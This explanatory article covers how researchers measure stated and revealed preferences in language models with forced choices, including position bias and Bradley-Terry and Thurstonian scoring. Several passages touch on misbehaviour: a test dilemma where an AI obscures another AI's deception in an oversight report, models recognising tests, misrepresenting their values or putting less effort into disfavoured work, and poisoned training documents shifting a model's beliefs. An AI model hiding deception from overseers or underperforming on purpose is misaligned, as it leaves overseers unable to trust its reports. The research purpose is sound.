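# Measuring stated and revealed preferences in language models with forced choices

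## What stated and revealed preferences mean for a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it produces a reply one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers who want to know what a model prefers mostly use forced choice, where the model must pick from a fixed set of options, usually two. They call the result a stated preference if the model only reports what it would prefer and nothing follows from its answer, and a revealed preference if they infer it from decisions the model makes. In both cases, they turn many answers into preference scores, one number per option, so that differences between the numbers predict which option the model picks. They then ask how far the reports and the choices agree, and how much of either can be explained by plain features of the options, such as how harmful or difficult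 a task is.

### The terms in economics

Economists once explained a buyer's choice by saying that she took whatever gave her more pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure amounts of pleasure accurately, and he kept only the order of a person's preferences. In 1938, Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Under his proposal, saying that a shopper prefers apples to pears means only that she takes apples when she could have had pears.

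Most economists use the revealed preference method without adopting the philosophy behind it. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) describes the usual practice as inferring a person's mental preferences from observed choices, and gives an example where this inference fails. A decision maker receives two candidates' files in a pile and picks candidate A. An observer concludes that he thinks A is the better candidate, but he never read the files and always takes the one on top. Language models have the same fault, known as position bias, which is a tendency to pick the option listed first (or second) regardless of its content.

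Rubinstein and Salant add that if economists treated a person as a robot that receives a choice problem and outputs an answer, the consistency of the answers would have no mental meaning. Studies of language models mostly accept that reading. They use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, which implies nothing about experience. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, contrast behaviourism, which holds that preferences only redescribe behaviour, with mentalism, which holds that they are real things underlying behaviour, much as electrons are real. Guala, a philosopher of economics, rejects both and takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on the chooser's beliefs and can have quite different underlying causes. On this view, which fits how the studies use the word, one can say that a model reliably picks poems over spreadsheets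 without saying what inside it causes those choices.

Economists also kept reports and choices apart for the practical reason that people overstate what they would pay. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 28 studies that measured both hypothetical and real payments using the same procedure. Across 83 comparisons, the hypothetical sum was on average 2.60 times the real one, but the median ratio was only 1.35, so a few extreme cases account for much of the average. For consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, put the average overstatement at 21%. Murphy and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which hypothetical and market behaviour correlated at 0.89. People can therefore exaggerate what they would pay and still rank goods in much the same order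 as when they pay. When a language model's stated and revealed preferences are said to "diverge", it helps to know whether they differ in size or in order.

### Three ways to draw the line

In people, stated and revealed preferences are fairly easy to tell apart by whether money changes hands. A language model's reports and choices are both text, and researchers have distinguished them in quite different ways.

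Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, put it between a general principle and a concrete scenario. They wrote 23 base questions, each of which sets two principles against each other. One asks whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, yes or no. The matching scenarios put the model in control of an autonomous car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into one other person or, in a second version, into two. Call the competing principles P₁ and P₂. The stated preference is the principle with the higher probability when the model gets only the general question, which Gu and colleagues estimate from ten paraphrases. The revealed preference is the principle with the higher probability given the scenario. They speak of a deviation when the two differ:

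arg max Pr(P) ≠ arg max Pr(P | context)

They found that small changes to a prompt could often flip the model's choice. Some of their pairs are weaker tests than others. One base question asks whether people put physical attractiveness above money when they choose partners, and in the matching scenario the model plays "Peter", who must choose between two women. Because the first answer is a belief about other people and the second is role-play, they can differ without any inconsistency in the model's own preferences. In a newsletter review, Nottingham, who works on the same problem, objects to this role-play and to a set of prompts in which the model's choice of pronoun after "the nurse" or "the engineer" is treated as evidence of gender bias.

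*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares models' stated and revealed preferences among 16 values, such as privacy, care and truthfulness, taken from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models. To measure stated preferences, Chiu and colleagues asked models which of two values is more important to uphold, without any context. They asked about every ordered pair of values in five wordings, for a total of 1,200 questions. To measure revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI system finds that another AI has been manipulating its test results, but shutting that AI down would halt trials that are helping terminal patients. The model being tested chooses whether the first AI will obscure the deception in its oversight report. Another model had labelled each action with the values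 that support it, and each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action. In the two models compared this way, the stated and revealed rankings were weakly negatively correlated.

In one of the five wordings of the stated-preference question, the model is asked which value it acts in favour of "in practice". Its answer still counts as a stated preference, even though the question is about behaviour, because the model only describes what it does.

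In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) count a choice as revealed only if the model must then carry it out. They had 20 models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, between two questions from Quora, or between two work assignments from GDPval, a set of realistic occupational tasks that OpenAI compiled. The model named its pick on the first line of its reply and then had to start on it. Wang and colleagues grant that the first line looks just like a stated preference, but say the work that follows makes it a revealed one. They used the method to find out which tasks models favour, and found that models chose tedious ones less often. The main experiments include no purely stated version of the same choices, so they don't measure how far stated and revealed preferences would differ.

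### Whether a hypothetical choice reveals anything

By this last standard, the scenarios with the car and the faked test results still measure stated preferences, only with longer prompts. Wang and colleagues object that Gu and colleagues' scenario was hypothetical, "not an actual choice that the model plausibly inferred it was facing". They draw on incentive compatibility, the principle from experimental economics that people have reason to choose truthfully when they will get what they choose. Older usage partly supports them. Rubinstein and Salant list what a person would do as emperor of Rome among mental preferences, which they separate from choice. But Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, treats hypothetical revealed preferences as one version of revealed-preference theory, alongside the version based on actual choices.

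Chiu and colleagues argue that a model's decisions in detailed scenarios should predict its behaviour better than its answers to direct questions about its values, because a capable model can misrepresent those values when asked. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, treat forced-choice answers as revealed preferences for a different reason. A researcher can inspect the computation that takes a model from a menu to a choice, including how strongly it leans towards each answer, whereas the same process in a person is hidden. This makes the model's choice rule easier to see, but doesn't show that the same rule applies when the answer has consequences.

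A harder case for the strict view comes from medicine. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models stylised clinical cases and had them diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. They separately asked how probable the illness was, and from the two answers they inferred how the model weighs missed cases against false alarms. Suppose a model puts the probability at 20% and diagnoses the illness anyway. Leaving aside deferral and random variation, it is acting as if a missed case is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, since 0.2 × (harm of a miss) has to exceed 0.8 × (harm of a false alarm). The stated preference is the ratio the model gives when the researchers ask for it directly. No patient's treatment depended on these diagnoses, but Wang and colleagues still cite the study as a direct assessment of revealed preferences.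 They have a fair reason to, because a medical assistant would give diagnoses in actual use, whereas a model that answers "swerve" is not driving a car.

It is also unclear on the strict view what the stake is for a model. Money gives people a reason to answer truthfully because they want it. Having to sort 160 words gives a model such a reason only if sorting words matters to its choices, which is what the experiment is meant to find out. It also can't be essential that the consequence really happens, because in the GDPval experiment Wang and colleagues cut the replies off at 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) without the model knowing. The experiment depends on the model treating the work as something it will have to do. Guala makes the same point about beliefs, so the question becomes whether a model treats a described situation as one it is actually in.

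Making the model perform the task has an advantage here, because recent models often recognise when someone is testing them, and a model that does so may answer a dilemma as an exam question. If it has to write the 160 words, it has to write them whether or not it suspects a test. But researchers can only impose consequences that fit in a reply or a closed test environment, so they can't give a model a real research fraud to conceal. Nottingham mentions two other routes, games in which the model acts over many turns and logs of real use, though developers hold most of the logs. For rare and serious conduct, a written scenario will often be the best an outside researcher can manage. It seems sensible to count choices in such scenarios as revealed, as most of the literature does, provided that one records whether the model had to act on its choice and doesn't assume it would choose the same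 way in both cases.

### Why the measurement is wanted

Researchers study these preferences largely to predict what models will do once people use them. Wang and colleagues worry that a model might steer conversations towards work it favours, or put less effort into other work. Gu and colleagues consider systems that take many steps on their own, where nobody can check each step. If a model's stated principles matched its decisions, a developer could predict those decisions by asking the model about its principles.

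Both the content and the stability of a model's preferences matter for alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Chiu and colleagues hope that a model's ranking of values can give early warning of deception or power seeking. Unstable preferences can also be exploited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. A dealer can keep offering her swaps until she runs out of money. An agent with such preferences that trades on someone's behalf could lose that person's money in the same way.

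Some philosophers think that preferences could ground claims about an AI system's welfare, or what is good or bad for it. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason for their work, but take no position on whether models have experiences or moral status. Inferring welfare from choices would also require the premise that a system chooses what is good for it. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a man who knows what makes him happy but, because of a fault in his "operating system", consistently chooses what makes him least happy. His choices would yield a perfectly orderly set of preference scores, but anyone who used them to judge his well-being would conclude that what makes him least happy is best for him.

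### Correlation, regression and residuals

The comparison of reports with choices needs a few statistical tools, and made-up numbers are enough to show how each works.

A pairwise comparison presents two options at a time. Three tasks, say a poem, a summary and a list to sort, make three pairs, and n options make n(n − 1)/2. If the model picks the poem over the summary, the summary over the list and the poem over the list, its picks rank the poem first, the summary second and the list third. A single pick shows only which option the model chose. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that a forced answer looks the same whether the model has a strong preference, is indifferent or is uncertain.

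Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). For paired scores x and y with means x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Suppose four tasks have stated scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and revealed scores of 1, 2, 3 and 14. The correlation r is about 0.85 rather than 1 because the last task lies far off the line through the other three. Multiplying every stated score by the same positive number doesn't change r. If shoppers say they would pay $2, $4 and $6 for three goods but actually pay $1, $2 and $3, the correlation is exactly 1, even though each stated price is double the price paid.

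Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The four tasks above are in the same order on both lists, so their Spearman correlation is 1, and the outlying 14 does not lower it. If the top two tasks swapped places on one list, the correlation would fall to 0.8.

A regression predicts one quantity from others. Take four tasks, two harmless and two harmful, and let the model's scores be 5 for writing a poem, 3 for sorting a list, 1 for drafting a scam email and −1 for writing a computer virus. The best-fitting prediction from harmfulness alone is

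score = 4 − 4 × harmful

where "harmful" is 1 for a harmful task and 0 otherwise. It predicts 4 for each harmless task and 0 for each harmful one.

The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. The poem's is 5 − 4 = +1 and the scam email's is 1 − 0 = +1, so the model picks both somewhat more readily than their harmfulness would suggest. Stated and revealed scores can correlate merely because both drop when a task is harmful, and comparing their residuals shows whether any agreement remains once harmfulness is taken out. The residuals can't simply be read as the model's "real" preferences, because they also contain measurement error and the effects of every feature the regression left out.

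## How the report and the choice are elicited

Take two tasks, writing a four-line poem about fog and putting forty place names in alphabetical order. To get a report, a researcher opens a new conversation with the model and sends a prompt like this:

> Here are two tasks.
> A: Write a four-line poem about fog.
> B: Put the forty place names below in alphabetical order.
> Which would you prefer? Answer with A or B and nothing else. You won't have to do either task.

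The model replies with a letter, the researcher records it, and the conversation ends. To get a choice, the researcher opens another new conversation, shows the same two tasks, and changes only the ending:

> Pick the one you prefer. Put A or B on the first line, and then do that task.

In the second procedure, called choose-then-perform, the model writes its letter and then writes the poem or sorts the list. The researcher again records the letter, and can check that the model did the task it chose. Wang and colleagues used this procedure in all their forced-choice experiments. The two prompts should otherwise be identical, because any other difference could produce a gap between the report and the choice that isn't caused by having to do the work.

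Each question gets a new conversation because earlier text in a conversation can change the model's answer. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had models choose which of two tasks to complete, sometimes after giving them an instruction. An instruction such as "you adore cheese" shifted the choices on tasks about cheese. When Gemma-3-27B, a model from Google, was told to play a cruel character, its preference scores correlated at −0.15 with its scores without the instruction. Earlier questions would have subtler effects, but a model that has just sorted forty names would still have that list and the letter it previously chose in its context when given the next pair.

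### Order, labels and probabilities

If the poem always came first, a model that tends to pick the first option would appear to prefer poems. Wang and colleagues therefore randomised the order of the two options on each trial, and several of their 20 models had a position bias large enough to make this necessary. On the GDPval work assignments, when the two tasks had equal preference scores, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by about 40 to 1. The direction can also vary within a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the second option with Quora questions and towards the first with work assignments.

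Randomizing the order cancels position bias on average over many pairs, but any single pair may be shown in only one order. Showing each pair in both orders cancels the bias within each pair, but takes twice as many queries. Suppose the model picks the poem 90% of the time when the poem comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The average is 65%, so the model leans towards the poem, and the 50-point gap comes from position. If the model picks the first option nearly every time in both orders, its choices are almost no evidence of which task it prefers. A scoring model can also estimate position bias as a separate term, though no correction recovers much about the preferences of a model that favours one position by odds of 257 to 1.

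Swapping the tasks also swaps their letters, so the researcher can't tell whether a model favours the first slot or the letter A. This doesn't affect the scores, because both tendencies cancel. The experiments in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) use randomly assigned identifiers instead of fixed letters. Gilg and colleagues have some evidence that the slot matters more than the label, at least in Gemma. They ran the same pair in both orders and copied the model's internal state at the end of the prompt from one run into the other, which often flipped the choice. In a follow-up, the flip rate was about 84% with the prompt otherwise unchanged and about 75% after they renamed the tasks 1 and 2. It was still about 31% when they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, so part of the copied state encoded which slot to pick. A model has to turn its preference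 for a task into a choice of slot before it can answer, so this isn't necessarily bias.

One way to measure how strongly the model leans is to ask it the same question repeatedly and count its answers. This requires some randomness in the replies, which a setting called temperature controls. At a temperature of 1, which Wang and colleagues used, the model draws each token according to the probabilities it has computed. At 0 it always takes the most likely token, so a 51% lean and a 99% lean look the same. Counting is also noisy. A model with a 70% chance of picking the poem will usually pick it between five and nine times in ten, and even with 100 samples the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points.

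The other way is to read the probabilities of the two answer letters directly. Before it writes anything, the model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, and converts those scores into probabilities. If z_A and z_B are the logits of the two letters, then

ln[P(A) / P(B)] = z_A − z_B

One pass through the model therefore gives the strength of the preference without sampling error. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses this relation to rank options from a single output token. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, used it with the choose-then-perform prompt that Wang and colleagues had written for their sorting tasks, and showed every pair in both orders. They also found that the answer letters received 1.000 of the total probability for every model. If the letters had received only 40%, the model would usually have opened with something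 else, perhaps an apology, and the ratio of the letters would have described only the minority of replies that began with one.

Reading the first token doesn't work for models that reason in writing before they answer, because the probability of the answer letter then depends on that reasoning. Some models allow the reasoning to be switched off, but doing so may increase position bias. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the models that didn't reason first had position biases about two and a half times as large as those that did on the Quora questions, and about four times as large on the work assignments. The models that reasoned were also more capable on the whole, so the reasoning may not explain all of the difference.

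### Which pairs to compare

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* covers every possible pair of items. This is the simplest policy, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of items. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes preference tests on 3,600 tasks, which make almost 6.5 million pairs. Instead of comparing them all, Anthropic ran 50 rounds of the Swiss system used in chess tournaments, which pairs tasks with similar results so far. If every task appears once per round, that comes to 90,000 comparisons, or 1.4% of the total. Few comparisons go to lopsided pairs, such as a poem against a request for help with sabotage. Close pairs are more informative, but position bias also decides them most easily.

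Wang and colleagues fixed their pairs in advance. They sorted 200 questions into ten categories, numbered them from 1 to 20 within each category, and compared each question only with those that had the same number in other categories. Each model saw 900 of the 19,900 possible pairs. They did the same with 180 work assignments from nine industries, which gave 720 pairs. This design works well for comparing categories, because each category is compared with every other one 20 times. It works poorly for comparing individual questions, because the model never chooses between two questions in the same category, and no chain of comparisons links question 3 in one category to question 4 in another.

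### Harmful options and refusals

If a researcher asks a model to choose between writing a poem and writing a phishing email, the model can pick the poem, or it can decline the whole request because part of it is harmful. A refusal chooses neither task, so counting it as a win for the poem exaggerates how often the model chose the poem. If the researcher discards refusals instead, the scores describe only the pairs that the model was willing to answer.

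Wang and colleagues largely avoided the problem in their questions by having a model screen 40,000 from Quora and leaving out the 1,864 it flagged as harmful. Anthropic deliberately included harmful tasks in its pool, and requests for help with harassment and hacking ranked lowest for all four Claude models it compared. Gilg and colleagues also kept harmful requests, including some from a collection designed to provoke refusals, and reported refusals separately from choices. They tested whether the mix of tasks affected the scores by removing one source at a time and refitting. Without the refusal-provoking collection, the scores of the remaining 3,600 tasks correlated at 0.99 with the originals, so in that model those harmful tasks hardly changed how the others ranked.

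Refusals can distort a comparison between reports and choices. A model asked only which task it prefers can answer "A" without doing the task, but a model asked to choose and perform one would then have to write, for example, a phishing email. When both options are harmful, a model might well give a letter as a report and refuse when asked to choose and perform. The resulting gap would show that the model has learned to refuse harmful work, but not that it ranks the two tasks differently in the two conditions.

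Refusals are easier to interpret when the model can explicitly opt out. Kumar and colleagues also let the model choose neither task and fixed the score of that option at zero, so a task scores above zero only if the model would rather do it than decline. An ordinary forced choice can't show this, because the model has to pick a task even if it would rather do neither. Opting out also differs from answering "equal" or "depends", which Mahajan and colleagues allowed, because those neutral answers don't show whether the model would turn down both tasks.

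### Whether having to do the task makes the answer truthful

Wang and colleagues' case for incentive compatibility, in which the model's stake is the task it will have to complete, is easier to examine with symbols. Let d(A) stand for how much the prospect of doing task A counts towards the model picking it. Let s(A) stand for everything else that counts towards naming A, such as how the answer will look to whoever reads it. Under choose-then-perform, and leaving chance aside, the model picks A when

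d(A) + s(A) > d(B) + s(B)

When the model only reports a preference, it does no work afterward, so d need not affect the comparison. The model could still report accurately what it would choose, but it could also answer from s alone. Requiring the model to do the task it picks makes d part of the comparison, but s can still influence the choice. If training has taught a model to name whichever task sounds more worthwhile, it may do that under both prompts, and under the second it will then carry out the task it named.

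Economists can make d outweigh s by raising the sums of money involved. Wang and colleagues similarly varied the length of the jobs, from 5 items against 10 up to 80 against 160. For the same length of output, models picked the shorter version more often when the job was tedious than when it was creative. This is decent evidence that the kind of work affects the choice, but without a report-only condition for comparison, it can't show that having to do the work made the difference.

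In some experiments, the obligation was also weaker than the term suggests. The model could not see the 300-token cut-off on the GDPval assignments, but it could reasonably conclude from the prompt that the real job would come later or not at all. The prompt introduced the question with "Before we assign it, we'd like to know which one you'd prefer". It also mentioned reference files that the model would receive "at the time of completion", followed by an instruction to begin work straight away.

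Kumar and colleagues' measurement depends even less on the work. They call the choice revealed because the model has to do what it picks, but they read the choice from the first token, before the model has done any of the work. Gilg and colleagues' copying experiment also tentatively suggests that Gemma has settled its choice before it begins to reply. In all these experiments, the work can influence the choice only through what the prompt leads the model to expect. The method still has value, since people also choose according to what they expect to receive, but the difference between a report and a choice may be only one sentence in the prompt.

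Later models may not expect to have to do the work they choose, because they could learn from published papers that these assignments end after 300 tokens. Even a small amount of such text can matter. Kumar and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents claiming that most people use AI to exploit others, and the model's stated beliefs about its users shifted even when those documents made up only 1% of the training text. Experimental economists avoid deceiving participants by having them make many choices and then carrying out one drawn at random. Researchers could similarly tell a model that a certain share of its chosen tasks will run to the end, and then run that share in full.

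Wang and colleagues also respond to the concern that models may recognise a test. They argue that in most of their pairs it is far from obvious which answer would be the "right" one. When neither option looks better to a reader, s(A) and s(B) are about equal, so d determines the choice. I expect this to protect the measurement more than the obligation to perform does, and it would also protect a plain report.

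### How the wording changes what is measured

A forced choice can elicit many things besides preferences, and only the wording of the question determines what a score means. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* uses the same format to ask which of two American cities has more people, a factual judgement. In another of its datasets, the model chooses which person to sacrifice and the chosen person counts as the "winner", so the highest score goes to the person the model would most readily sacrifice.

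Anthropic tested six versions of its question on Claude Mythos Preview. The standard, formal version presents two tasks with the words "It is entirely up to you which of them you would like to complete". A casual paraphrase asks for a preference without asking the model to do the task. Another version adds that other agents will complete whatever is left, which should affect the model's choices if it picks tasks because they would otherwise go undone. The remaining three ask it to complete the task that seems most enjoyable, most engaging and most helpful, respectively.

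Task scores from the different wordings of the question correlated with one another at between 0.73 and 0.89, excluding the "most helpful" wording. Scores for "most helpful" correlated at only 0.48 with scores for what the model preferred, so either set accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. In one example, the model chose to develop an art experience about an animal's sensory world over designing a cheap water filter, though it described the filter as more useful. Anthropic concludes that what the model wants to do differs from what it considers most helpful. The results show at least that the model didn't answer every version of the question by picking the more useful task.

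The casual and formal versions resemble the pair of prompts at the start of this section, since only the formal one requires the model to do the work. Their scores agree fairly well, which suggests that the obligation to perform doesn't overturn the ranking. But the two versions also differ in tone, and some of the disagreement will be noise. Separating the effects of obligation, tone and noise would require the correlation between two runs of the same wording, and a casual version that does require the work.

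For four of the versions, Anthropic also compared the scores with the model's internal representations of emotion concepts, measured just before the model replied to each task. The formal, casual and "most enjoy" versions gave nearly the same result. In all three, "awestruck" and "infatuated" were among the strongest positive correlates, and "indifferent", "resigned" and "docile" were the strongest negative ones. With "most helpful", the top three were "desperate", "self-confident" and "valiant", and the bottom three were "bored", "mystified" and "melancholy". Anthropic's description suggests that it used one set of internal readings per task for all the versions. If so, a different ranking of the tasks would by itself produce different correlates, so this result may not be separate confirmation that the helpfulness question measures something else.

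Some questions offer options that the model can't carry out in its reply, so its answers are reports. Anthropic also asked whether the model would prefer a change to its own circumstances or a situation in which it helps a user or avoids a harm. The default wording began by saying that the question came from the company's model welfare team. Claude Mythos Preview chose the change 83% of the time over saving a user a few hours, but only 12% of the time over sparing someone a minor harm such as an insult. Because mentioning who is asking could affect the answers, Anthropic repeated the test with a neutral wording and two others, one of which added that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare.

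The description of the task can matter as much as the question. Kumar and colleagues varied who would benefit from the same creative and tedious tasks. Before they trained it further, Qwen3-32B favoured work that a user needed over work for a third party by odds of nearly 5 to 1, and over work that nobody would read by about 19 to 1. The poem about fog has no stated reader, so a model's answer may depend on whether it treats the poem as being for the person asking or for no one.

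## Turning choices into preference scores

The simplest score for an option is its win rate, the share of its comparisons in which the model picked it. Win rates are easy to compute, but they depend on what each option was compared with. Suppose a model chooses between a poem and a sorting job 20 times and picks the poem 15 times. It also chooses between the sorting job and a scam email 80 times and picks the sorting job 72 times. The sorting job has won 5 + 72 = 77 of its 100 comparisons, so its win rate is 77%. This is higher than the poem's 75%, even though the model usually picks the poem when choosing between the two.

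Most studies save queries by comparing only some pairs, so an option's win rate depends partly on which opponents it was given. Under the Swiss pairing that Anthropic used for its 3,600 tasks, popular tasks are mostly compared with other popular tasks, so win rates bunch around 50% and obscure much of the ranking. Researchers therefore fit a scoring model that estimates all the scores together and accounts for the strength of each option's opponents.

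### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option i a score β_i and assumes that the log-odds of choosing i over j equal the difference between their scores:

ln[P(i over j) / P(j over i)] = β_i − β_j

In the example, the model picks the poem over the sorting job at odds of 3 to 1, so the poem's score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. It picks the sorting job over the scam email at 9 to 1, so that gap is ln 9, or about 2.20. The model never compared the poem with the scam email, but the two gaps add up to 3.30, which predicts that it would pick the poem at odds of 27 to 1. The central assumption of Bradley-Terry is that odds multiply along a chain in this way. If the model picked the poem over the scam email only 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1, no set of three scores could reproduce all three choice rates.

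With hundreds of options and thousands of comparisons, the scores never match every pair exactly, so a computer searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. These scores predict the same number of wins for each option, against the opponents it faced, as it actually got. An option that faced weak opponents therefore gets a lower score than one that won as often against strong opponents.

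Position bias enters as one more constant, α, which is the extra log-odds an option gets from being listed first:

ln[P(first) / P(second)] = β_first − β_second + α

Suppose the model picks A 9 times in 10 when A comes first and 5 times in 10 when A comes second. With A first, the odds of picking the first option are 9 to 1:

β_A − β_B + α = ln 9 ≈ 2.20

With B first, the odds are even:

β_B − β_A + α = ln 1 = 0

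Adding the equations gives 2α ≈ 2.20, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2(β_A − β_B) ≈ 2.20. The score difference and the position term are therefore both about 1.10. Without position bias, the model would pick A at odds of 3 to 1, or 75% of the time. When A came second, the choices were even because A's higher score and B's better position cancelled out.

Many studies convert these scores to Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, by multiplying by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7. The gap of 1.10 becomes about 191 points. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 that the model picks the higher-scored option, and a gap of 200 means it does so about 76% of the time. For the Quora questions, Wang and colleagues found that the gap between a model's most and least favoured categories was typically more than 600 points. At a gap of 600, the model picks the favoured category about 97% of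 the time.

Wang and colleagues fitted α separately for each model and each set of tasks, and left it out of their reported scores. This works well for a modest bias. With a bias as severe as Llama 3.3 70B's on the work assignments, an answer about two equally scored tasks provides about one sixty-fifth as much information about the scores as an answer from an unbiased model. A severe bias is also harder to estimate, with Llama 3.3 70B's at 964 ± 90 Elo points, compared with 5 ± 21 for DeepSeek V3.

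A single α is also accurate only if the first slot has the same pull in every pair. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer task descriptions may strengthen the pull. If so, one constant would correct too little for pairs with long descriptions and too much for pairs with short ones.

### The Thurstonian model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a different scoring model. They gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of events, such as the model receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. Nothing followed from the answers, so these are stated preferences. In the Thurstonian model, each option x has a utility that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with its own mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The chance of choosing x over y is the chance that a draw from x's distribution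 exceeds an independent draw from y's:

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The mean serves as the preference score. The formula can describe the language model's choices even if the model makes no such draws internally.

If all the variances are equal, the Thurstonian and Bradley-Terry models are hard to tell apart. After rescaling, their predicted probabilities for the same gap in scores never differ by more than about one percentage point. Their predictions differ somewhat more for chains of comparisons. From the 75% and 90% in the poem example, Bradley-Terry predicts that the language model would pick the poem over the scam email 96.4% of the time, while a Thurstonian model with equal variances predicts 97.5%. It would take many answers to find out which is right.

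The two models can differ a lot when the variances are unequal. Suppose a poem and a vaguely described research project both have a mean utility of 1, but the poem's standard deviation is 0.5 and the project's is 2. A sorting job has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The language model then picks the poem over the sorting job 92% of the time and the project over the sorting job only 69% of the time, but splits evenly between the poem and the project. Bradley-Terry can't reproduce this pattern, because the even split would give the poem and the project the same score, so they would have to beat the sorting job equally often.

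Giving each option its own variance doubles the number of values to estimate, to about 1,000 for 500 options, and estimating each variance well requires comparisons with both high- and low-ranked options. Wang and colleagues compared each question with only nine others, which would have provided little data for estimating a separate variance, so Bradley-Terry was the more sensible choice.

### Averaging over both orders

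Mazeika and colleagues did not use a position term. They ran most prompts ten times at a temperature of 1, swapped the order of the options, and pooled the answers. For the model that picks A 90% of the time in one order and 50% in the other, pooling gives 70%, compared with 75% using the position term. This reduces the gap between the options from 191 to 147 Elo points.

They defend pooling the two orders by arguing that a model forced to answer expresses indifference by always picking the same letter. In their example, GPT-4o chooses between a car and a sum of money. It picks the car in both orders when the sum is $1,000, and the money in both orders when it is $10,000. At $3,000, it answers "A" in both orders. They also found that, across a wide range of models, pooling made the fitted scores much better at predicting choices left out of the fit.

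A constant bias towards the first option would explain the car example equally well. It would decide the choice when two options have similar scores, but be too weak to matter when their scores are far apart. The accuracy result compares pooling with no correction for order, but not with a position term. This result is good evidence that researchers should correct for order, but weaker evidence that a model which always answers "A" is indifferent.

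The choice of correction matters a great deal when a model is strongly biased towards one position. Suppose a model's true score difference between two options is 1, so that without position bias it would pick the better option 73% of the time. Suppose also that it favours the first slot by 257 to 1, as Llama 3.3 70B did. It would then pick the better option 99.9% of the time when that option came first and 1% of the time when it came second. Pooling the two orders gives 50.4%, which looks like indifference. Fitting a position term could in principle recover the 73%, but only with a very large number of answers.

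### Fitting while choosing the pairs

The 500 descriptions make 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly. Mazeika and colleagues therefore alternate between fitting scores and choosing new pairs. They begin with a random set of pairs in which every option appears equally often, and fit the Thurstonian model to the answers. From the pairs they haven't asked about, they pick those whose options have similar fitted means and have appeared in few comparisons. If too few pairs meet both conditions, they loosen the conditions and, if necessary, fill the batch with random pairs. Then they ask the language model about the new pairs, refit, and repeat. With the same number of queries, this method predicted choices more accurately than picking pairs at random.

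In an optional last step, the researchers can fill in answers for pairs that the model never saw, wherever the fitted scores predict the answer with high confidence, and then fit the scores again. This can steady the estimates, but it adds no evidence about what the model would choose. If the scores wrongly place a task at the bottom, the added answers will repeat the mistake, so the fit should be tested only against the model's real answers.

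### What zero means

Forced choices determine only the differences between scores, because adding 100 to every score changes none of the predictions. The researcher therefore has to decide where to put zero, and usually sets the average score to zero. If a task then scores −50, the model prefers it less than the average task in its pool, but may still be quite willing to do it. Removing the harmful tasks from a pool would lower the score of every remaining task, even if none of the model's choices between them changed.

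It also makes no sense to say that the model likes one task twice as much as another because its score is twice as high. Moving the zero point changes that ratio. Researchers can, however, ask at what quantities two goods have equal scores, because that doesn't depend on the zero point. Mazeika and colleagues did this for numbers of lives saved in different countries. They fitted a curve for each country X,

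U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

where N is the number of lives, and looked for the numbers at which two curves reach the same height. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan.

The logarithm makes such rates sensitive to small gaps in scores. If two countries have the same slope a, one life in the second is worth N lives in the first when ln N equals the gap between their curves divided by a. A rate of 10 to 1 requires a gap of only 2.3a, the same amount the score rises when the number of lives saved in one country goes from 1 to 10. If a model's choices depend only weakly on the number of lives, a slight preference between countries produces a very lopsided exchange rate. The figure for GPT-4o therefore reflects both how it ranked the countries and how weakly its choices depended on the number of lives.

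Scores can also lack a common zero within a single study. Because Wang and colleagues compared only questions with the same number, their 200 questions fell into 20 separate groups of ten. Adding 100 to every score in one group would not change the predictions for any pair they tested. Their fitting method keeps scores close to zero, which makes the average score in each group zero. This amounts to assuming that the ten questions numbered 3 are as attractive on average as the ten numbered 4. The assumption has little effect on averages for whole categories, but any comparison between individual questions from different groups depends entirely on it.

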